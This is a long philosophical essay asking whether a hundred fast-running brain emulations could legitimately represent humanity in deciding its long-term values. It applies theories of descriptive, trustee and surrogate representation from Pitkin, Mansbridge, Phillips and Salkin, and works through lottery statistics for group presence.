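# Can a few emulated people represent humanity? Descriptive, trustee and surrogate representation in deciding its long-term values

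## What would it mean for emulated people to represent humanity?

Whole brain emulation would reproduce a particular brain as a computer program, closely enough that the program thinks and acts as that person would. No one has done this for a human being. An emulated person could probably think much faster than a living one, so some writers on the long-term future have suggested that a few emulated people could spend what felt to them like centuries working out what humanity ought to value, while little time passed for everyone else. They would be deciding on behalf of billions of people who took no part. Political theorists have long argued about what entitles one person to represent another, and their accounts can help us judge whether such a group would represent humanity or merely rule it.

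Suppose one hundred emulated people discuss humanity's long-term values for a century of their own time, in the name of the 8 billion people now alive. At the end they deliver a verdict, and an institution carries it out.

### Emulation and its speed

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may catch the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for the hundred because, in a century of discussion,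 they would mostly meet questions they never considered in life, and only an emulation gives much reason to expect the answer the original person would have reached.

To build an emulated person, researchers would record a living brain's activity, preserve the brain after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick, image the sections, trace the neurons and their connections, and fit a working model to the result. By October 2026, they had got as far as running a model of a fly's wiring. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) modeled the brain and nerve cord of one female fly with 172,433 simple neurons. Without any training, the model steered a simulated body to 95% of the odor sources around it. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a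 human brain, but they generated its connections statistically from scan data and left out learning, so it does not reproduce any particular person's brain.

An emulated person could think faster than a living one because a program's speed depends on the machine that runs it. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second and sends signals at roughly a hundred meters a second or less, while a computer chip switches billions of times a second. A fast enough computer would take the emulated brain through the same states in the same order in less time. If the simulated surroundings ran at the same rate, the person would notice nothing odd.

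Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that modeling one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations a second. At that rate, running the 86 billion neurons of a human brain in real time takes very roughly 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations a second, and running a hundred people a thousand times faster takes 100,000 times as many. Memory and the links between processors limit large simulations more than arithmetic does, and in 2025 simulating any mammal's brain even in real time strained the hardware. The thousandfold speed-up is therefore an assumption, made here because it gives convenient numbers. At that speed, a century for the emulated people takes a little over five weeks in the outside world.

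### Reflection by a few minds

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out its values before making irreversible choices. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses it under that name in *The Precipice* (2020). The case for waiting is that present values probably contain serious mistakes. Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago. An immediate, binding vote of all humanity on the whole shape of the future would make the same mistake with today's opinions, and Soares mentions such a vote as a plan that would not realistically work.

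Waiting also has a downside, since someone has to keep the world stable for as long as the reflection lasts. Soares remarks in a footnote that a short reflection is better than a long one if it is enough, and that the calendar time "may be quite short" if uploaded humans, aligned AI systems or both do much of the thinking.

The footnote is in tension with the rest of the essay. Soares holds it morally imperative that no small subset of humanity directly decide how the future goes, and wants whoever gains that power to hand the question to a process that leaves room for moral growth. But if that process consists largely of uploaded humans, someone has to choose them, and the footnote gives neither a number nor a method. Soares suspects that it would hardly matter whose values the process started from, but this is a prediction about where reflection leads and doesn't settle who has the right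 to do the reflecting. Other writing on emulation has not filled this gap. For example, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions that emulations might eventually take part in a long reflection or provide a "ground-truth" for human values, but puts both roles outside its scope.

Ten years before Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already proposed a scheme with only one deliberator. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) describes a way to state a goal for a powerful AI without writing out human values by hand. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process and letting its result define the goal. Christiano later summarized his proposal's two main ideas in a reply to the online forum question *What is paul-boxing?* The first is to pick one person and define a model of them as the simplest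 one consistent with their observed inputs and outputs. The second is to ask what the person would do in a favorable environment, which in the 2012 scheme means ample time and unlimited computing power. The person finally produces the definition of a quantity, and the AI's goal is to maximize that quantity.

Whatever this one person concludes becomes the goal for everyone, so the scheme is the extreme case of a few minds speaking for billions. Christiano considered it the first precise goal that would not obviously end terribly, but not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Two features make it stranger than the case of the hundred. First, the model of the person is defined by inputs and outputs, so it may be only a simulation in the sense of Zanichelli and colleagues, unless the simplest program that behaves like a person also works internally as the person's brain does.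 Second, the AI need not run the program. As one participant noted in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the scheme, the AI only has to reason about what the program would probably output, so the one person deliberating for humanity might never exist.

Others in that discussion doubted that one person could cope. Someone who spends a hundred years in a box on a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would probably begin by making a very pleasant place to work, and might then create a community for company from emulations of themselves or other people. But the first person's early decisions about the environment could shape all the later ones in unforeseeable ways. One participant said it was "far too hard for one person" to create the other people, organize them productively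 and keep everyone's values, including the first person's, from drifting in the meantime.

These worries are all about whether a single mind would get the answer right. Even if someone had such stamina and judgment that none of them applied, it would still be unclear what right that person had to answer for 8 billion others. The same doubt applies to a group of a hundred.

### Four views of representation

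Most discussions of that right begin with the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) defines "to represent" as to "make present again". On this definition, a representative makes absent citizens' voices, opinions and perspectives present in policymaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, a survey of the subject, calls the definition inadequate because it leaves open what becomes present and how. Pitkin studied how people use the word "representation" and found four views of it, each with its own test, except for one that has hardly any.

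Formalistic representation concerns a representative's institutional position. It has two sides: authorization, the process by which the representative gains the position, and accountability, the ability of the represented to punish the representative or get a response. For the hundred, the questions are whether they hold their places legitimately and whether anyone can sanction them. This view sets no standard for how well representatives act, so if both answers are yes, a foolish verdict would not count against them.

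Descriptive representation means resembling the represented, whether by looking like them, sharing their interests or having lived through similar things, and the test is how accurate the resemblance is. Symbolic representation depends on what a representative means to people, in the way that a monarch may stand for a nation, and the test is how far the represented accept the person in that role. Substantive representation means acting on others' behalf, and the test is how far the outcomes that representatives promote serve the best interests of the represented. Some theorists identify those interests with the preferences that people express, and others with an objective standard.

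One group can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a worldwide lottery picks the hundred, they match humanity closely in age, sex, region and religion, and they reach a wise verdict, but most living people find the thought of taking direction from software repellent. The group does well on the descriptive and substantive tests and badly on the symbolic one. The formalistic result depends on who set up the lottery and whether anyone can remove a deliberator. A defender and a critic of the arrangement could each be right by a different test. Pitkin believed that people could settle part of such disputes by saying which view they meant. But she never explained how the four views fit together, and she sometimes called the concept of representation paradoxical because different views can demand contradictory things of the same representative.

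Of the tests of representation, the substantive one becomes the hardest to apply when the decision is about long-term values instead of ordinary politics. A farmer can compare a new water law with the needs of the farm. But the hundred must work out what people's interests are once someone has thought them through, so the people outside have no finished list of interests to check the verdict against. They can check it against what they want today, but the point of the reflection is that those wants may change.

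### Seven components, three of them unclear

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists seven components that political representation has on almost any account. All seven are easy to identify for a member of a legislature, but several are not easy to identify for the hundred emulated people.

| Component | A member of a legislature | The hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Representing party | One elected politician | 100 emulated people |
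| Represented party | The voters of a district | The 8 billion people now alive |
| What the representative represents | Opinions, interests, needs | Unclear: the values people hold now, or those they would hold after reflection |
| Main activity | Debating, voting, advocating | Deliberating for a century, then giving a verdict |
| Setting | A parliament | Computers running about a thousand times faster than life |
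| Audience | Colleagues, voters, the press | Unclear: the institution, the 8 billion, or only one another |
| What is left out | Views that no member voices | Unclear, and perhaps impossible to add later |

The third row is difficult because most people have never formed an opinion on questions such as how many minds the far future should contain. If the hundred represent people's present opinions, they have little to represent, and a survey would cost less. They could instead represent what people would think after long reflection, but nobody holds those opinions yet, and no living person can confirm that the hundred have reported them correctly.

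The audience matters more than its place near the bottom of the list suggests. Under the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld's account, which the encyclopedia cites as a fully general theory, someone is a representative if a relevant audience accepts them as one. For the hundred, the obvious audience is the institution that will carry out their verdict. If that institution is the relevant audience and accepts them, they represent humanity on Rehfeld's account, even if most of humanity has never heard of them. This is a coherent use of the word, so calling people representatives does little by itself to establish their right to decide.

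As an audience, the 8 billion could read the verdict but could hardly follow the argument that led to it. An hour of speech inside the emulation takes under four seconds outside it. If each of the hundred speaks for one hour a day, they produce about 3.65 million hours of talk in a century, and a living person who listened for eight hours a day would need about 1,250 years to hear it all. A week of public debate about an interim report would keep the deliberators waiting for 19 years, unless someone slowed or paused them. In practice the living would depend on summaries that someone would have to write.

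Safety measures could narrow the deliberators' audience further. In the discussion of Christiano's scheme, one participant argued that the program containing the simulated person should take no input and give out its result blindly, so that the AI outside could not influence the people inside. This would also cut the deliberators off from the people they represent. For most of the century, until they finished, they would account for themselves only to one another.

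All representation leaves something out. A legislature leaves out whatever no member voices, but voters can elect someone else next time. The hundred leave things out in less familiar ways. Because scanning destroys the brain, the group can contain only people who accepted that procedure or whose brains others preserved, so everyone whose religion or temperament rules it out is missing. A lottery among volunteers would not include them. The hundred's memories of ordinary life stop at the scan, while their memories of one another keep growing, so by the end none of the 8 billion shares most of what each of them has lived through. People not yet born are also missing, although a verdict on long-term values concerns them more than anyone now alive.

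The emulation itself may omit something. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Their candidates include hormones, the supporting cells around neurons and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond. If the builders left out a detail that shapes, for example, attachment or grief, all hundred deliberators would have the same gap, and none could correct the others. An institution that had already acted irreversibly on their verdict could not undo any resulting mistake.

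Three accounts from political theory could still support the claim that the hundred represent humanity. On the descriptive account, they represent the 8 billion by resembling them in traits or experience. On the trustee account, which goes back to the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, they do what they judge to be good for the people they represent, even where those people would prefer something else. On the surrogate account, they speak for people who had no part in choosing them, just as a legislator may take up the cause of a minority whose members vote in other districts.

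## Could a small group represent humanity by resembling it?

On the descriptive account, the hundred emulated people represent the 8 billion by being like them. Americans argued over this idea in the 1780s, when opponents of the proposed federal constitution complained that only the rich would sit in a national assembly. James Madison, who defended the constitution, thought it an advantage that voters in large districts would pick people wiser than themselves. Madison's side won, and Phillips (2000) recounts in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence* that the question then largely dropped out of politics until campaigners on gender, race and disability revived it in the 1970s and 1980s.

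Most democratic theorists have rejected the idea that representatives should resemble the people they represent, often joking that nobody would want fools to represent fools. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) gives the idea a qualified defense. She accepts that a representative's first task is to serve people's substantive interests and that resemblance alone does not ensure this. In the 1970s, the political scientist Irene Diamond studied New Hampshire, whose legislature had a higher share of women than any other state's, and found that most of these women did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers with little desire for a political career. So resemblance is worth having only where it helps representatives do their work or brings some other benefit that outweighs its drawbacks.

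Shared experience counts as resemblance, so a legislator who has farmed is to that extent a descriptive representative of farmers. Emulated people can resemble others in this way because they keep their memories, even though their simulated bodies could look like anything. An emulated farmer who no longer has a field could still draw on the memory of losing a crop when the hundred discuss how much risk humanity should accept for the sake of a larger future.

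### Drawing a sample or reserving seats

An assembly can resemble a population in two ways. In the microcosmic form, the whole assembly is a representative sample, in practice chosen by lottery. In the selective form, most members are chosen another way, such as by election, and the designers reserve seats or redraw districts to bring underrepresented groups closer to their share of the population.

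A microcosmic body, drawn by random sample, tends to be less able than an elected one, because people who run for office have often spent years learning the work. From her experience of New England town meetings, Mansbridge thinks a random sample of Americans would make a plausible legislature, though a less able one than Congress, and she advises keeping such bodies advisory and experimental for a good while. The hundred would have a century to acquire skills, which would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it, since practice does not make everyone a good judge. Having an institution carry out their verdict irreversibly would go directly against her advice.

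The selective form sacrifices little talent, provided that whatever has kept a group out has nothing to do with ability. But someone has to decide which groups get seats, and that decision may encourage people to think of themselves as members of a subgroup first and strengthen the assumption that all members of a group are alike. Voters may also monitor a representative less closely if that person resembles them. One Black member of Congress described Black voters' "shameless loyalty to their incumbents" as both an advantage and a disadvantage.

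Mansbridge recommends selective seats only where the selection process pushes a group below the share it would get by chance. Scanning would do that because some people would refuse it, and commerce might do it too. The economist Robin Hanson expects businesses to copy the most productive people in huge numbers, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he predicts that emulated people will be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. If organizers drew the hundred from existing emulations, they would get an accurate sample of a very unusual population.

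Whoever chooses the group could instead hold a lottery among living people, scan the winners after death, and reserve seats for groups in which many people refuse to take part. But if most members of a strict religious community reject the procedure, its reserved seat goes to one of the few who accept it, who may be the community's least typical member.

### Hearing perspectives and weighing interests

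Critics of reserved seats ask where the list of groups would end. In 1981, James Morone and Theodore Marmor wrote about American health boards and asked whether left-handers and redheads should have representatives too. Mansbridge answers by separating two functions of a democratic assembly.

The deliberative function is to work out which policies are good for everyone, which are good for particular groups, and where those groups' interests conflict. To do this, the assembly should ideally include at least one member who can speak for each group that might add something relevant. Left-handers, for example, should take part in discussions of surgical instrument design but have no special claim to a place in most others. The aggregative function is to reach a legitimate decision when interests still conflict after deliberation, and it requires giving each group with an interest at stake weight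 in proportion to its numbers.

If the hundred ended in full agreement, their reflection on long-term values might be pure deliberation. But suppose that after a century sixty of them want a future with as many happy people as possible, forty want fewer people with much longer lives, and no further argument changes anyone's mind. They then have to vote or bargain, and it matters how many people outside the group support each side.

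Resemblance matters more for the hundred than for a legislature. A legislature can aggregate people's interests without resembling them, because its members want to be re-elected. A right-handed representative who will lose the next election by neglecting left-handers, for example, has reason enough to vote as left-handers wish. The hundred won't face another election, so unless someone devises another incentive, only their resemblance to the 8 billion keeps their votes in line with the interests of the 8 billion.

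Mansbridge thinks the selection of members for a deliberative assembly should work to some degree against useless or harmful views, rather than reproduce every opinion in society. That is reasonable advice for a parliament, but people choosing a group to decide humanity's long-term values may have mistaken values themselves, which would make them poor judges of which views are useless or harmful. For example, a Roman choosing such a group would probably have left out anyone who thought slavery was wrong.

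### One seat for 80 million people

With 100 seats for 8 billion people, each seat represents 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. If a simple lottery fills the seats, a group that makes up a share *p* of humanity gets 100*p* seats on average, and the chance that it gets none is (1 − *p*)^100.

| Group's share of humanity | People | Expected members | Chance of no member | Chance of three or more |
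|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 10 | under 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 240 million | 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 1% | 80 million | 1 | 37% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0.1 | 90% | 0.02% |

A group of 80 million people would have one member on average, but more than a third of draws would give it none. A group of 8 million would have none in nine draws out of ten. The assembly would need about 300 seats to give the group of 80 million a 95% chance of at least one member, and about 3,000 to do the same for the group of 8 million.

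Chance also distorts vote totals. If 55% of humanity favored one side of a question, that side would fail to win a majority of the hundred in about 18% of draws. Organizers who knew the true shares could correct this by weighting some votes more heavily, but weighting can't help a group that has no member among the hundred.

Reserved seats would do better for small groups, because each deliberator belongs to many groups at once. One woman might be the only Quechua speaker among the hundred, the only nurse and one of a few grandmothers. A hundred carefully chosen people could therefore include a member of each of several hundred groups. But they could not cover every combination of groups. Sorting people by sex, four age bands, six regions and five religious outlooks gives 2 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 240 combinations, more than twice the number of seats. The combinations matter because a young woman's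 experience of a religion may differ greatly from an old man's. In a published conversation with Asenbaum, Phillips says she would no longer put gender, race and culture in separate chapters, as she did in 1995, because theorists now pay far more attention to how forms of disadvantage intersect.

Mansbridge calls the presence of a single member of a group a threshold presence, and contrasts it with presence in proportion to the group's numbers. In theory, deliberation needs only the threshold, since a fact or insight has to be raised only once. In practice, she argues, disadvantaged groups usually need proportional presence, for four reasons. Several members produce more and better ideas than one, especially ideas that go against prevailing opinion (synergy). A lone member may not dare to voice an unpopular position, and the others may doubt that anyone else holds it (critical mass). Assemblies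 do much of their work in committees, and one person cannot sit on all of them (dispersion). Finally, members of any group disagree with one another, and one person cannot convey the full range of their views.

Dispersion hardly matters for the hundred, because they have a century and can consider questions one at a time, all together. If they split into committees, the organizers could copy a lone member and send one copy to each committee, since in Hanson's account a copy begins with exactly the memories and mental habits of the original.

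Copying helps much less with synergy or critical mass. Five copies of one nurse start with the same ideas, and their agreement gives no reason to think other nurses would agree. If three different people are enough for a critical mass, a group must make up about 6% of humanity, or some 500 million people, to have a 95% chance that three of its members are included.

Time could make up for part of this. Mansbridge grants that right-handed people can learn many of the relevant perspectives of left-handers by reading, talking and living with them, and the hundred would live together for a very long time. But anyone who was the only member of their group would be outnumbered throughout. Tate (2023), in *Descriptive Representation under Group Conflict Scenarios*, reviews research on American politics since Mansbridge's article and describes pressure on women and minority legislators to moderate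 their positions and speak up less. Some do so to win votes, which the hundred would not need, but others do so to gain acceptance, which might matter a great deal to the hundred.

Mansbridge's most important reason for giving a group more than one representative is that views within the group vary. Her example is two Black members of Congress in the 1980s. William Gray, who chaired the House Budget Committee, did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat a visa. She thinks that a Congress with both men represented Black Americans far more richly than it would have with only one. Her reason applies fully to the hundred deliberators. With one seat for every 80 million people, a group as large as Germany's population could have a Gray or a Crockett, but not both. The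 other 99 deliberators might study that one person's outlook for decades and still not know which parts of it were unique to that person.

### Four contexts in which resemblance matters

Choosing representatives who resemble the people they represent has drawbacks, so Mansbridge recommends it mainly in four contexts. Resemblance improves deliberation when interests are uncrystallized or when groups distrust each other. It brings benefits beyond the quality of decisions when a group has historically been treated as unfit to rule or when acceptance of the government is low.

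Interests are uncrystallized when people have not yet worked them out or put them into words. After communism fell in Eastern Europe, hundreds of new parties had to work out what they stood for, and one in Poland named itself Party X. Voters in that situation cannot choose a representative by platform, but they can choose someone with a similar background and expect that person to react to new issues more or less as they would.

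Mansbridge gives an example from 1993, when Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the United States Senate. Another senator had added an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew a design patent that featured the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun had almost certainly never mentioned such an issue in her campaign, and without her the amendment would have passed unnoticed. She objected and defeated it by persuading enough colleagues to change their votes. Her constituents could not have instructed her to do this, because they did not know the issue would come up.

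Long-term values are an extreme case of uncrystallized interests. Hardly anyone has a settled view on whether parents should be able to choose their children's deepest desires, or whether people should live for ten thousand years if they could. But deliberators whose lives are similar to those of the people they represent might notice the same dangers and take offense at the same proposals as those people would. Of the four contexts, uncrystallized interests give the strongest reason to want the hundred to resemble humanity.

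It also affects which form of resemblance to prefer. Mansbridge advises voters to choose a representative who resembles them in the characteristics that bear on the issues they expect to arise. For questions about the far future, nobody knows which characteristics those are. Religion, having children or having once been seriously ill might matter most. Reserved seats can match humanity only on traits the organizers list, whereas a lottery also roughly matches it on common traits that nobody has thought of. For uncrystallized interests, then, a lottery with a few reserved seats looks better than a list of quotas.

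However, resemblance becomes a less reliable guide to how living people would react as time passes, because the emulated deliberators and the living share no new experiences after the scan. In the first year, an emulated nurse's reaction to a proposal is fair evidence of how living nurses would react. After she has spent ninety years with the same 99 companions, her reaction is much poorer evidence, and the group will probably settle the hardest questions late in its deliberations.

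Resemblance also helps when groups distrust each other, because people speak more openly to someone who has lived as they have. Mansbridge describes how supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of sexual equality in the United States Constitution, rejected alternative wording from Birch Bayh, a sympathetic male senator whom they distrusted. She suspects that a female senator might have persuaded them and that the new wording would very probably have led the states to ratify the amendment. The wider evidence is mixed. One study she cites found that Black constituents were more likely to contact a Black representative than a white one, while another found no such effect for women. Tate's 1996 survey found that Black Americans with a Black representative felt better represented but did not trust the government more.

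All of these benefits depend on contact between representatives and the people they represent. If one in every 10,000 of the 80 million people represented by a seat wrote a letter each week, the deliberator would receive 8,000 letters a week. An outside week lasts about 19 years for the deliberator, so this would be little more than one letter a day, and each could get a careful reply. But the whole correspondence would have to fit into the five weeks that the century takes outside, and there would be no letters if the organizers sealed the computer for safety.

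The third context is one in which a group has historically been considered unfit to rule. When a group has long been absent from government, people come to think its members cannot govern, and seeing them govern changes that belief for everyone. Mansbridge compares this with women's sport, which changed what people expected of all women, not only athletes. She cares most about the effect on more powerful groups. Colonial powers told much of humanity that it could not govern itself, so choosing deliberators mostly from former colonial powers would repeat that insult in a decision more important than any before it.

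The fourth context is low *de facto* legitimacy, meaning that many people do not in fact accept an institution's right to decide. A council of emulated people would start with no such acceptance anywhere. Seeing members of their own group take part can make people feel as if they were present themselves, but with a hundred seats, most groups of 8 million would have no member on the council. Resemblance can also provoke resistance. Tate reports survey research showing that Barack Obama's presidency strengthened some white Americans' sense of themselves as a threatened group.

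### Likeness without accountability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four arguments that Anne Phillips makes for descriptive representation. First, members of disadvantaged groups benefit from role models in office. Second, justice requires some compensation for past and continuing exclusion. Third, representatives who belong to a group bring up interests that others overlook. Fourth, a commitment to diverse representation revitalizes democracy by increasing participation and strengthening the legitimacy of its institutions. *Women's Good Political Representation* (Celis and Childs 2023), which draws on Phillips's 1995 book, gives similar versions of the first three, but its fourth is that women have a different relationship to politics and would introduce different values and concerns.

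The role-model and participation arguments assume that politics continues. A girl who sees a woman in parliament may stand for election herself twenty years later, but the hundred sit once, deliver one verdict and have no successors. This makes the justice argument stronger, because no later assembly can make up for a group's absence from an irreversible decision. The argument from overlooked interests also applies fully, for much the same reasons as the case of uncrystallized interests.

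Another of Phillips's arguments applies even better to the hundred. The more freedom representatives have to use their own judgment, the more it matters that they are roughly like the people they represent, because judgment draws on experience. It hardly matters who they are if they only carry out a program that voters have already approved. The hundred have no such program and would have to rely on their own convictions, which political theorists call gyroscopic representation. By this argument, likeness matters more for them than for any legislator.

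Hanna Pitkin objects that descriptive representation leaves no room for accountability. As Celis and Childs report the point, people can answer for what they have done but not for what they are. If an emulated nurse endorses something that appalls living nurses, they can complain about her choice, but by a purely descriptive standard she has done nothing wrong as long as she still resembles them. If she no longer resembles them, they can hardly hold her accountable for that.

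In Britain, for example, the share of women in the House of Commons rose in 1997 from just over 9% to just over 18%, mainly because the Labour Party had taken steps to select more women. When the Labour government then decided to end special benefits for single parents, many people might have expected the new women MPs to resist. Phillips asks what right they would have had to do so, since they had stood as Labour candidates and voters had not given them a mandate to speak for women.

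Phillips sees two ways to respond. A group can choose its own representatives, as Māori voters in New Zealand do through a separate electoral roll. This makes the representatives accountable to the group but tends to confine them to its affairs. A society can also share out seats more evenly and leave the members free to use their own judgment. Phillips prefers this option and accepts that it offers little accountability. Celis and Childs quote her as calling the outcome a shot in the dark that is "far more likely to reach its target" when those shooting are not mostly men.

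A century of reflection also makes it hard for descriptive representatives to stay accountable to their groups while acting on their own changed views. In her conversation with Asenbaum, Phillips says that accountability may require representatives to hold back on concerns that have become all-important to them since they took up the role. Suppose a devout Catholic among the hundred loses her faith in the sixtieth year. By Phillips's principle, she may owe it to the world's Catholics to keep presenting the view she arrived with. But the reflection is meant to let people change their minds for good reasons, and she isn't reflecting if she may never act on such a change.

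### Emulated people as a class

Even if the organizers balanced the hundred by age, sex, region, religion and every other trait they could think of, all the deliberators would be emulations, unlike almost everyone they represent. If there were no other emulations, emulated people would be about one in 80 million of the people alive and would hold every seat. Phillips warns that when an assembly comes from a single "social caste" and its members are free to use their own judgment, nothing guarantees that they represent anyone but themselves.

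Emulated people would have interests of their own. They would need computers and electricity, and they would have reason to care about who may pause, copy or delete them, whether each copy gets a vote, and how much their welfare counts beside that of biological people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the prospect of digital minds with far stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. The online *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* gives the example of a state that pays every citizen, human or digital, the same basic income. If digital citizens become numerous enough, the payment has to fall below what a human being needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom suggest exploring a bargain in which digital minds receive 99.99% of society's resources and humans 0.01%, which might still leave humans very well off because the economy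 would be so large. A hundred emulated people judging this bargain would themselves be among the digital minds receiving the 99.99%.

Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, concludes that legislators from working-class backgrounds represent working-class constituents better than other legislators do, once one looks beyond recorded votes. This finding can also support a more hopeful view of the hundred. Those legislators no longer do working-class jobs, yet their background still shapes what they do, and every emulated person has a biological background. They all grew up in bodies, went hungry and fell ill, and many would have living children. But a legislator has usually left working-class work a few decades ago at most, and still goes home to the district. By the end of the century, most of the hundred would have been emulations for longer than they were biological.

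Hanson forecasts that emulated people's lives will differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of farmers and foragers, and that they will reject many values we hold dear. He derives much of this from fierce competition for work, which the hundred would not face. His view of aging, which does not depend on competition, is that any brain becomes inflexible as it adapts to a particular environment. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that an emulated person would have a useful career of perhaps a century. If he is right, the hundred would be least able to rethink their views at about the time they had to agree on a verdict.

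The theorist Suzanne Dovi, whose work Celis and Childs discuss, holds that the best descriptive representatives have strong mutual relationships with the people they represent and feel they share a fate with them. The hundred would share some of humanity's fate, since a war that destroyed the power supply would kill them too, but they would not suffer the effects of a famine or a pandemic. Running at a thousand times normal speed, they could hardly keep up a friendship with anyone outside.

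Adding or reserving seats would not solve this problem, because the scan gives every member the characteristic in question. Biological members could not join either, because the discussion would go a thousand times too fast for them. The organizers could run the emulated people at ordinary speed, but they would then lose the main reason for using them.

An assembly of biological people would have the opposite bias, and that bias would matter just as much if most future minds are digital. The organizers might therefore let the hundred deliberate on everything except how to divide resources and rights between biological and digital people, and leave that to a body with members from both groups, working at ordinary speed. But many of the largest questions about the long-term future, including how many minds it should contain and of what kind, depend on that division, so the hundred could finish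 little of their work until the slower body had decided.

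## Does representing people by group assume that each group is all alike?

If the organizers reserve one of the hundred seats for the world's nurses, they seem to believe that only a nurse can speak for nurses. Mansbridge thinks the greatest drawback of reserving seats is that it strengthens essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity that no outsider can have. Some campaigners have stated this assumption openly. In 1789 a group of Frenchwomen wrote that a man, however honest, could not represent a woman, and the American minister Antoinette Brown said much the same in 1852.

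### From "only a member" to "any member"

As an argument, the objection to representing people by group runs like this:

1. Only a member of a group can represent that group.
2. If so, membership must give every member something that representation requires and that no outsider can acquire.
3. If every member has this, any member can represent all the others, whatever else divides them.
4. If no outsider can acquire it, the members of one group cannot represent any other group.
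5. But some members represent their group badly, and some people represent outsiders well.
6. So it is false that only a member can represent a group.

The weak point is the idea that membership is all a representative needs. A defender could say that membership is necessary but not enough, just as medical training is necessary but not enough to make a good surgeon, so it doesn't follow that any member will do. It still follows that nobody can represent a group they don't belong to. That would prevent the hundred from representing humanity, because most groups of 8 million people would have no member among them and so no representative.

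The idea that any member of a group can represent the whole group also implies that one human, however chosen, could represent humanity, since humanity is a group. The other 99 of the hundred deliberators would then be unnecessary.

Groups have often refused to accept just any member as their representative. When Clarence Thomas, a Black judge, was nominated to the United States Supreme Court in 1991, the Congressional Black Caucus and the NAACP, a leading civil rights organization, opposed him. Many women's groups likewise decided not to support every woman who ran for office. Mansbridge treats both decisions as milestones. In a 2002 article, Suzanne Dovi argued that not "just any woman, black, or Latino" would do. She thinks a representative should have strong relationships with members of a disadvantaged group, including its dispossessed subgroups, whom the better-off members most easily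 forget.

In her dissertation, *Informal Political Representation* (2018), the philosopher Wendy Salkin considers whether people who speak for a group without holding an elected position must belong to the group or resemble its members. She concludes that this is not a strict requirement, but that there is good reason to accept a weaker version of it. In her later book, *Speaking for Others* (2024), she calls the weaker version the descriptive preference principle.

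One argument for preferring members, which Salkin discusses in the book, is that outsiders may be unable to understand a group's values. If that were strictly true, it would defeat the purpose of giving the group a seat. Suppose only people raised in a certain monastic tradition can grasp why silence matters to them. A monk among the hundred would grasp it but could not explain it to the other 99, who would have to take his word for it or ignore him. He could only use what he knew to cast his one vote in a hundred. A seat helps the hundred deliberate only if its holder can explain at least part of his group's outlook to the others. But if outsiders can learn part of it from him, they could also learn part of it from books or from living near a monastery. The monk may still know far more and notice things they would miss, but this is a difference of degree.

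### How minorities inside a group disappear

Mansbridge traces the problem to the way people form categories. Most people who hear the word "table" picture something brown with four legs, and forget the tables with other colors or numbers of legs. When they think of a social group, they usually picture the members with the most power. Feminist organizations that appealed to "sisterhood" mostly described the concerns of white middle-class women. Black feminist writers objected, but some then described Black women as having a single "Afrocentric standpoint", which repeated the mistake on a smaller scale. In these cases, the concerns of the less powerful members merged into those of the others without anyone having to decide to leave them out.

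Drawing on the work of Barbara Ransby, Salkin gives an example from the American civil rights movement. Many people saw the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King Jr. helped to lead, as speaking for Black southerners in general. Its founders concentrated on voting and on dignified treatment in public places. But many Black southerners were destitute sharecroppers who could barely afford bus fare even after the buses were desegregated. In Salkin's view, when a representative puts the interests of a group's dominant members first, outsiders who might have helped the other members never hear from those members. Favoring the dominant members can also widen the gap in power within the group.

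According to Mansbridge, visible biological markers such as skin color make this worse because they encourage people to attribute whatever a group has in common to biology rather than history. For example, many Black Americans distrust the police because of what the police have done. An observer who associates that distrust with skin color may come to see it as part of being Black, and so expect it of a Black immigrant who arrived last year.

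Mansbridge doubts that anyone can entirely stop thinking of a group's members as all alike. She recommends making room for dissent inside organizations and writing about groups in the plural, for example "women's perspectives" instead of "the woman's perspective". The hundred could easily adopt both habits, but dissent within a group requires at least two of its members, and many groups would have only one among the hundred.

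### A shared perspective with opposed opinions

The political theorist Iris Marion Young was skeptical of having representatives mirror groups, and her challenge led Mansbridge to write the 1999 article. Young objected that likeness between representatives and constituents "says nothing about what the representative does". In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she describes representation as a differentiated relationship: the representative is connected to the represented but is not identical with them, and could not be, since they differ among themselves. Salkin quotes her as saying that no single common interest overrides the diversity of their other interests, experiences and opinions.

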